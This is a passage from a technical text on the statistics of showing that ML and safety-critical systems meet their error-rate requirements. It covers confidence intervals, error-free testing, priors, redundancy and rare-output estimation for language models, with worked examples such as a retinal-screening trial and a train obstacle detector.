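Independence matters most. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, voting would not help and p could be no higher than 0.0002, which is 620 times stricter than 0.124. Partial dependence can also make the system miss too many signs. Suppose glare hides the sign on 1% of approaches, so the network misses it in every image, and on the other 99% the network misses 9% of images independently. Its overall miss rate is just under 10%, which meets the requirement of 0.1, but the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times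 the permitted share.

Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false. Successive images come from one camera moving through one scene, and the network always gives the same output for the same image. He says he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and that testers must use realistic, correlated data instead of relying on it when they check whether the system meets them. He also argues that random behaviour lies between that of a perfect network and one that is always wrong, and that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction.

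The point about testing is sound, but it makes the per-image limit of 0.124 less important. As the glare example shows, the requirements are guaranteed to meet the objective only if misses are independent. But one of Pai's requirements applies directly to the system, whose probability of failing to confirm a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Testers who check this on enough whole approaches will find the effect of glare. Developers can then use the per-image limit as a design goal, to judge roughly how good the network has to be before those tests are worth running. A supplier who showed only that the network met the per-image limit would not have shown that the system met its safety objective.

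Pai also notes that the analysis does not deal separately with unusual or disturbed images, such as those altered by an attacker. According to Pai, p stays constant only while the distribution of inputs does, so the requirement has to state how long engineers expect that distribution to remain stable.

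## Estimating the error probability from test results

Pai requires the whole sign-detection system to miss fewer than one sign in 5,000 over all the approaches it will ever make. Testers see only a sample of these. If they count k errors in n tests, the obvious estimate of the error probability is k/n. For example, a detector that misses 5 of 1,000 people has an estimated miss probability of 0.5%.

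A second sample of 1,000 people would probably give a different count. Even if the true probability were exactly 0.5%, the chance of counting exactly five misses would be only about 18%. Testers therefore also need a range of probabilities that fit the count.

### The exact confidence interval

If the tests are independent and the inputs arise as they do in use, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, the same kind that Pai used for his 12 images. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn this into a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. For 5 errors in 1,000 tests, the limits of the 95% interval are:

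- **Upper limit, 1.16%:** the value of p at which 5 or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%.
- **Lower limit, 0.16%:** the value of p at which 5 or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%.

The count is therefore consistent with a detector that misses one person in 86 and with one that misses about one in 600. If the requirement were a miss probability of at most 1%, the estimate of 0.5% would be well below the limit, but the testers could not rule out a true miss probability above 1%.

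Testers can choose the width of the interval when they plan the test. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates the sample sizes needed. For a classifier that finds 90% of positive cases, a 95% interval that extends at most 5 percentage points either way needs 145 positive cases, and one that extends at most 2.5 points needs 562. Only positive cases count towards these totals, so if one frame in a hundred contains a person, testers need about 14,500 frames to get 145 positive cases.

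### Tests without any errors

Safety engineers often plan a test that the system passes only if it makes no errors at all. A system with error probability p gets through n independent tests without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a confidence level C, testers choose n so that this probability is at most 1 − C, which gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Error probability to rule out | Error-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
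|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. (This limit is one-sided. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is about 3.7/n.) Showing that a system meets Pai's limit of one missed sign in 5,000 takes about 15,000 whole approaches without a miss. Stricter targets soon require an impractical number of tests, so they need other kinds of evidence.

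Such a test is also hard to pass. A system with a true error probability of 1 in 10,000, ten times lower than a limit of 1 in 1,000, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 tests. Testers who plan in advance to tolerate one error need about 4,740 tests. They cannot simply repeat the first test until the system passes, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. If the developers retrain the model after a failure, they have a new model and must restart the count from zero.

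### Starting from a prior belief

A 95% confidence interval does not mean that the true value lies between these particular limits with a probability of 95%. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds. To give a probability for p itself, testers need a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about p before the test. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). After k errors in n tests it becomes

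Beta(a + k, b + n − k),

so a and b work like errors and correct outputs from an earlier test. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every value of p is equally likely beforehand. For 5 errors in 1,000 tests, it leads to a 95% range of 0.22% to 1.16%, close to the exact interval.

The prior matters much more if the test finds no errors. The table gives results for 1,000 error-free tests. The upper limit is the value that p is below with 95% probability.

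| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after the test | Upper limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Pessimistic, Beta(2, 98) | 2% | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.027% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same upper limit as the rule of three. The optimist's upper limit is one sixteenth of the pessimist's, although both saw the same test results. The optimist's limit was already 0.030% before the test, so nearly all of the optimist's confidence comes from the prior. A supplier who uses such a prior has to justify it separately, for example with records from an almost identical system.

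Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, use uniform priors so that the test results alone determine the range. They say an informative prior can narrow the range, but warn that the choice can be arbitrary and introduce bias. A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it assigns 99% probability to error rates above 1%, which few people would believe of a finished detector. For a safety claim, at least, this assumption is cautious.

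### When the test inputs differ from those in use

The detector described earlier missed people in 0.5% of daytime frames and 4% of night-time frames. Suppose its supplier tests it on 10,000 frames with people, 90% of them taken by day, and counts 85 misses. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 0.7% to 1.05%. For the delivery service, which drives mostly at night, the true miss rate is 3.3%, about three times the upper limit. Testing 100,000 frames with the same mix would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred near 0.85%.

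According to the clause on statistical evaluation in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, testers cannot obtain a hard upper bound on the error rate, but they can determine a confidence interval on a maximum error for a given input distribution. A key assumption is that the test data are sufficiently similar to the production data. The clause is right about the bound, because a finite sample does not show how the model handles inputs outside the sample.

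The clause also considers it appropriate to over-represent events that are rare but have a high impact, so that their frequency in the data reflects risk instead of probability. This gives testers more information about the dangerous cases. But it also makes the test data differ from the operational profile on purpose, and the clause does not mention the correction needed to recover the error probability in use. Testers can make that correction by weighting each kind of input by its share of the profile:

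estimated p = Σ wₕ · kₕ / nₕ

Here wₕ is the share of kind h in use, and kₕ is the number of errors in nₕ tests of that kind.

Suppose people in dark coats at night make up 1% of a car's encounters, but testers devote 500 of their 1,000 tests to them. They count 40 misses in those tests and 2 in the other 500, which cover ordinary encounters. The raw error rate is 4.2%. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of encounters gives 0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 8%, or about 0.48%.

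Over-representing people in dark coats makes the weighted estimate less precise. It is only about as precise as one from 600 randomly chosen encounters, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the two misses in ordinary encounters. But a random sample of 1,000 would have included only about ten people in dark coats, too few to estimate their 8% miss rate well. The estimate also depends on accurate weights. If dark coats made up 3% of encounters instead of 1%, the estimate would rise to 0.63%.

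*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) criticises TR 5469 on other grounds. TR 5469 describes AI as a combination of a model, which represents information, and an algorithm, which uses it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin objects that this description does not fit adaptive control. NASA flew an MD-11 airliner by engine thrust alone, using a neural network to translate the pilots' ordinary commands into thrust. The network kept learning during the flight. Such a controller issues commands, and wrong commands can cause harm, but TR 5469 treats the algorithm as having no functional safety role of its own. Ladkin adds that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", and concludes that it will not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

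Ladkin remarks only that using statistics to evaluate safety-related software is controversial. But his example also raises a problem for the clause on statistical evaluation. A controller's commands move the aircraft and so help determine the controller's next inputs, which means the input distribution depends on the system under test. If the controller also keeps learning, the set of inputs on which it errs changes too. Testers would have to test whole flights with the learning switched on, and could not rely on recordings of flights under another controller.

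### When the tests are not independent

As with the dark coats, a detector's errors on successive frames of the same person tend to go together, so each extra frame adds little information. Anglin uses a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

B is the number of tests per cluster (here, frames per person), and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. The effective sample size is the number of tests divided by the design effect. With 1,000 people, 20 frames each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 20,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 1,000, one per person.

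Anglin simulated a classifier that was right about 90% of texts on average, with a ρ of about 0.1. For 20 authors with 30 texts each, the design effect is 3.9, so the 600 texts provide about as much information as 154 independent texts. Even intervals based on this effective sample size were slightly too narrow, containing the true value in 93.0% of samples, because 20 authors are few for estimating the variation between authors. A further correction for the small number of authors raised this to 94.7%.

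Treating related trials as independent can make intervals much too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) examines how language models reason in games, using repeated trials that shared the same prompt, game and history. Intervals that allowed for this were a median of 4.1 times as wide as those that treated the trials as independent, and 7.6 times as wide when the models were pooled. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a factor of 4.1 means that 17 of these trials carried about as much information as one independent trial.

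Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test without errors, because the results do not vary. If a detector finds the person in all 3,000 frames from 150 encounters, the safe course is to count encounters instead of frames. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2% on the error probability, rather than the 0.1% it would give for frames.

### When the test set helped to choose the model

Suppose developers train 100 candidate models, each with a true error probability of 5%, and test them on the same 1,000 examples. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best model will make about 34 errors. Its estimated error probability is then 3.4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 4.7%, which excludes the true value. The estimate is too low because choosing the model with the fewest errors favors one that was lucky on these examples. Real candidates tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes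 this bias smaller, but only a fresh test set removes it.

TR 5469 proposes keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by having a separate team or organisation do the testing. NIST applies this idea to whole companies in a programme it announced in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST withholds the test data from developers so that the data cannot enter training sets and inflate the scores.

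### The trial of a retinal-screening system

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a person has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, which is damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had authorised in any field of medicine. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial.

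Between January and July 2017, ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Specialist photographers took a second, more detailed set of images of each person. Readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's outputs, and their majority verdict was the test oracle.

The planners set the criteria for success in advance. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity (recall) below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each with at most a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly. The planners calculated the required number of participants by assuming true values of 85% and 82.5%. Both the system and the centre produced a usable result for 819 participants.

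| | Correct outputs | Estimate | 95% interval | Value to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 people with the disease | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 people without it | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 77.5% |

The trial met both criteria. The estimated sensitivity also exceeded 85%, which Abràmoff and colleagues describe as a "superiority endpoint", but the interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not rule out a sensitivity below 85%. The system missed an estimated 12.8% of people with the disease, and the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 18.2%.

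The design also dealt with the three assumptions. An outside company locked the system before the trial and kept IDx away from it, so nobody could adjust it to the participants. The analysis counted one result per person, based on the worse eye, instead of treating the two eyes as independent tests. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs, as they would in ordinary use.

Partway through the study, the organisers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough people with the disease. This made the sample differ from the intended patients, so the plan included a correction for this. The uncorrected specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%, and the correction raised it to 90.7%.

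An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the clinic photographs and the less selectively chosen patients. The oracle had also become stricter, because the centre's photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the system's did. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of the clinic alone.

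Of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, 40 had no complete grading from the centre. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above 75%. The system gave no result for another 33 because of poor images. Ten of these people had the disease, but the error figures do not cover such cases.

Newer systems have gone through similar trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three studies of a system called AEYE-DS, with data from 2020 to 2023. Several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer. In the first study, sensitivity was 93.0% (95% interval 83.3–97.2%) and specificity 91.4% (88.2–93.7%), against goals of 82% and 87%. Both lower limits exceed the goals, but only by a little over one percentage point.

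The sensitivity interval is wider than that of IDx-DR because far fewer participants had the disease. The published percentages imply that 57 people had it and that the system detected it in 53 of them. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present the sensitivity of 93% as higher than that of IDx-DR, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. In the other two studies, which used a handheld camera, the lower limits for sensitivity were 79% and 80%, below the goal of 82%. One of those studies drew its participants from the first study, so it is not independent confirmation.

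### Current advice on error bars

Outside regulated fields, many evaluations have no intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, reported any statistics. NIST has begun to publish guidance, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about testing language models and agents.

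A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, one run determines its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the benchmark could have contained other questions. The probability of error in use corresponds to generalized accuracy, and only if the benchmark questions resemble those that users will ask.

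Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that the method often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do, but requires more assumptions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency in a model's answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables and a task about logical fallacies, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently. Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty from inconsistency, so running 100 questions five times is not equivalent to 500 independent tests.

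The main dispute is about the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, which many evaluators use:

k/n ± 1.96 · √[(k/n)(1 − k/n)/n]

Bowyer and colleagues argue against using the normal approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the interval shrinks to the single point zero, as if the error probability were known exactly. They recommend a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%. The exact interval is also safe, but in their view wider than necessary.

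Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works well when its assumptions hold, but point out that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples. Anglin's simulations support them, since Wald intervals sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less when there were fewer than 50 cases and accuracy was high. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, but disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same questions. In his simulations, their Bayesian method had poorer worst-case coverage than an older formula by Bonett and Price and ran much more slowly. For small samples, all three advise against the ordinary bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the test results.

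When the error probability is low, a large number of questions does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate. With 5 errors in 1,000 tests, the Wald interval runs from 0.06% to 0.94%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the detector meets a limit of 1%. The exact and Wilson intervals have upper bounds of 1.16% and 1.17%. If the true error probability is 0.1%, 37% of test sets of 1,000 questions will contain no errors, and the Wald interval for each of them will run from 0% to 0%.

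## Supporting claims about errors too rare to appear in tests

A SIL 3 safety function that acts often or continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. One machine running continuously would take about 3,400 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would take about 3.4 years.

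Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not unreasonably strict.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the first failure comes after 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, that would take 114 years. They also considered fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first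 fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear at ten runs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

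A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.01% chance of running for another 10 million. Even if all ten earlier projects that used a development method met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one only a 92% chance of doing so.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, even though another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

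These arguments don't depend on the software's internals, so they also apply to trained models. A claim of a very low error rate requires an assumption beyond the test results, and the claim is only as credible as that assumption.

### Redundant channels

Engineers can have several channels make the same judgement separately, so that an error in one does no harm. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that vote. If each is wrong on one input in a million and their errors are independent, two or more are wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Testers could measure each program's error rate and calculate the failure rate of the vote from it. If the errors might not be independent, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

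They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that systems built by teams who never communicate still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everybody. Suppose two detectors each miss 4% of obstacles. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 0.16% of the time. Suppose instead that one obstacle in ten is hard to see, and each detector misses 31% of those and 1% of the rest. Each still misses 4% overall, but even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss the same obstacle 0.97% of the time, about six times as often.

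Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that redundancy with diverse software versions brings some gain in reliability over a single version, but supporting a claim of one failure in 10 million hours requires a figure for that gain.

### An obstacle detector for freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate such a figure for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They treat one such failure in 10 million hours as tolerable because a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train.

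The worked example assumes that a train meets an obstacle, or conditions that degrade its camera images, twice in 24 hours. The whole system may then miss at most about one obstacle in 830,000. Published results suggest that no image classifier, learned or conventional, misses fewer than 2%, and the example uses 4%. A single channel would therefore miss obstacles tens of thousands of times too often.

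The proposed design has two levels of redundancy. Each module contains a neural network and a conventional image-processing program with separate cameras and processors, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three such modules and brakes unless all three agree. It therefore runs into danger only if all six channels miss the obstacle. With independent errors the probabilities multiply:

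| | Chance of missing an obstacle | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module, two channels | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tolerable | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

By this calculation, the system is almost 300 times better than required. Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module, while the correct figure from their inputs is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but this does not affect the final result. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, but this leads to false alarms, which the calculation leaves out.

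Two tests are meant to support the inputs. The first estimates how often the network misses obstacles, and uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many cards a collector must draw on average to own every card in a set. If card i turns up with probability pᵢ, the answer is

E(X) = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, with x from 0 to infinity.

If ten cards are equally common, it takes about 29 random draws on average to see them all. In tests of a network that recognises obstacles, the "cards" are classes of obstacle images that the network treats alike. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing on the way. Testers draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared, and repeat this many times to learn how many draws are usually enough. They then suppose that there is one more kind of obstacle, with probability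 pᵤ, that the network does not recognise, and calculate how many draws would probably reveal it. If it does not turn up in that many draws, they conclude that the network's classes are complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose this test because plain sampling needs too many images to establish a very small error probability. But every image of the unknown kind is a miss, so ruling out that kind is the same as ruling out a miss probability of pᵤ. By the rule of three, that takes about 3/pᵤ images, or 3 million for a kind that makes up one obstacle in a million. The test therefore needs about as many images as plain sampling. This design hardly needs a test that uses fewer, because a few hundred images are enough to check a miss rate of around 4%. Even channels that missed 10% of obstacles would give a system rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, just within the permitted rate.

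The result therefore depends on the two channels being independent, which the second test examines. For each image, an algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's output. Testers then use a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical association, to see whether the two channels' pixel patterns are related. If they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network.

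This does not measure what the calculation requires, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey boulder at dusk. A chi-squared test that finds no association shows only that any association was too weak to detect in that sample. The study proposes the test for the two channels within a module and assumes that the three modules are independent. It describes both tests but runs neither on data.

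A test of independence would have to rule out very rare common causes of failure. A cause that hid one obstacle in 830,000 from all six channels would use up the entire allowance. To rule that out directly, testers need about 2.5 million independent encounters in which the channels never all fail together. At two encounters a day, that takes 30 million hours, the same time as testing the whole system. Testers could stage encounters faster, but they would then have to show that the staged obstacles were as varied and as difficult as real ones.

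If each of the six channels misses 31% of the hard-to-see obstacles from the earlier example, which make up a tenth of the total, and 1% of the rest, it still misses 4% overall. But the system then has 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is 74 times the tolerable rate and more than 20,000 times the calculated rate.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults, and they propose certification under another standard, ANSI/UL 4600. They also suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. This seems more promising, because radar may easily detect an obstacle that is hard to see in a camera image. The added sensors make shared misses less likely but don't establish how probable they are.

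### Simulation and importance sampling

In a simulator, testers can make dangerous situations as common as they like and correct for this afterwards by weighting, as with the over-represented people in dark coats. This is importance sampling. If R(x) is the probability of input x in the simulation and Q(x) again its probability in use, the error probability is

p = Σ R(x) · [Q(x)/R(x)] · e(x),

where e(x) is again 1 for an erroneous output and 0 for a correct one. Each error counts with the weight Q(x)/R(x), so an error on an input that the testers made a thousand times more common counts for a thousandth.

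Suppose one obstacle in 100,000 appears in dense fog. Testers simulate 1,000 encounters, half of them in fog, and the detector misses 20 obstacles, all in fog. The weight of each miss is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the estimated miss probability is 4 in 10 million. Random sampling would need 2.5 million encounters on average to produce one miss.

The estimate looks strong enough to support a very strict claim, but it covers only the danger the testers thought of. The 500 encounters without fog produced no misses, which rules out only a miss rate above about 0.6% in clear conditions. The estimate also depends on the simulated fog affecting the detector as real fog does, and the figure of one in 100,000 needs supporting evidence.

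Adaptive multilevel splitting requires less advance knowledge of where the errors are. Testers score each simulated scene by how close the detector comes to missing the obstacle. They keep a fixed fraction of the worst scenes, such as a tenth, make varied copies of them, and repeat the process with the copies. If the detector starts to miss obstacles after six rounds, the estimated probability of a miss is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

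Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews this and other estimators for neural networks. Most of the work is on image classifiers and estimates how often small random changes to an input alter the output. Zhao emphasises that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a model, and regards how to get from such estimates to a claim about a system as an open research question.

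### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's analysis implies that a strong claim needs a strong prior belief. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most engineers can justify. In 2011, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

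Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher rate that the claim has to rule out. The least favourable prior puts the share θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After T hours without a failure, confidence that the rate is at most b is at least

θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)].

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system has at most one failure in 100 million hours, and want 95% confidence that it has at most one in 10 million. They need 8.3 million failure-free hours of operation, instead of the 30 million they would need without the prior belief. One million hours, already a long test, raises their confidence only from 90% to 90.8%. If they start at 50% instead of 90%, they need 33 million hours.

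The method is useful because it prevents anyone from relying on more optimistic assumptions than they have stated, but it does not justify the 90% figure. For a small conventional program, engineers might justify it with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. A trained obstacle detector has no comparable specification, and published miss rates of several per cent are a poor basis for believing that it will fail only once in 100 million hours.

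### Evidence from driving

Field data don't depend on a simulator being realistic, but they accumulate slowly. *Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American traffic had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

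That is the most favourable case. With a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting a limit on it, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human driving.

Less severe crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison of the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same areas. The taxis had 96% fewer intersection collisions with other vehicles that led to a reported injury (95% interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (95% interval 76% to 98%). Both intervals are far from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the reductions.

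The same mileage provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, 56.7 million miles would result in about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54% chance of having none. The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark because it includes rural roads and motorways that a city taxi may never use.

The reduction in injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, but estimating its size requires assuming that the ratio of deaths to injuries is the same for self-driving taxis as for human drivers. The ratio could be higher for the taxis if the software's few remaining errors occur at high speed. If a fleet takes years to drive far enough to measure the death rate directly, its software will be updated many times, so the total will combine results from a series of versions rather than describe the current one.

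### Rare outputs of language models

If a language model answers a billion queries a day, an output with a one-in-a-million probability per query will occur about 1,000 times a day. Unlike testers of trains and cars, researchers can run the model cheaply and, if they have its parameters, examine the internal numbers it computes while producing an output.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrow version of the problem. They defined a distribution of inputs, such as random strings of English words, and estimated how often a chosen token, which is a short piece of text, would be the model's first choice for what comes next. To find the true probabilities, they ran three small models on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.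 Each estimation method they tested could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no instance of the token.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position in the input separately. The other changes the input one token at a time in a random walk that favours high-scoring inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

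The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs and don't require finding one that produces the target token. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap should be zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal state for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

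Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than QLD, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions and found the same pattern on the four they had held back. They remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail completely. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input, and nobody can find an input that makes it return a chosen value, but the probability of that value is easy to calculate.

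The ranking depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton's measure of accuracy is undefined for estimates of exactly zero, and many were zero, so Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD systematically overestimated.

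Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal state. Its estimates centred closer to the truth but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. QLD did better when the score penalised underestimates heavily. This scoring seems right for a safety claim, since the worst error is to estimate zero probability for a real danger.

People usually worry about whole behaviours rather than single tokens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) considers behaviours such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. This is an erroneous output if the criterion is that the model must refuse. Each query has some probability of producing the behaviour if a user repeats it many times. The method measures this probability for a small set of queries and extrapolates how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger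 set.

The extrapolation uses a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let q(n) be the probability of erroneous output that is exceeded by only one query in n. For large n and many kinds of distribution, −ln q(n) is multiplied by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor twice more gives about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

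The forecasts were checked against larger sets of up to 90,000 queries. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

This accuracy is useful for a warning, but not for showing that a rate is below a strict limit. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The method assumes that users will send the same mix of queries as the testers did, and nobody has checked it over more than three orders of magnitude.

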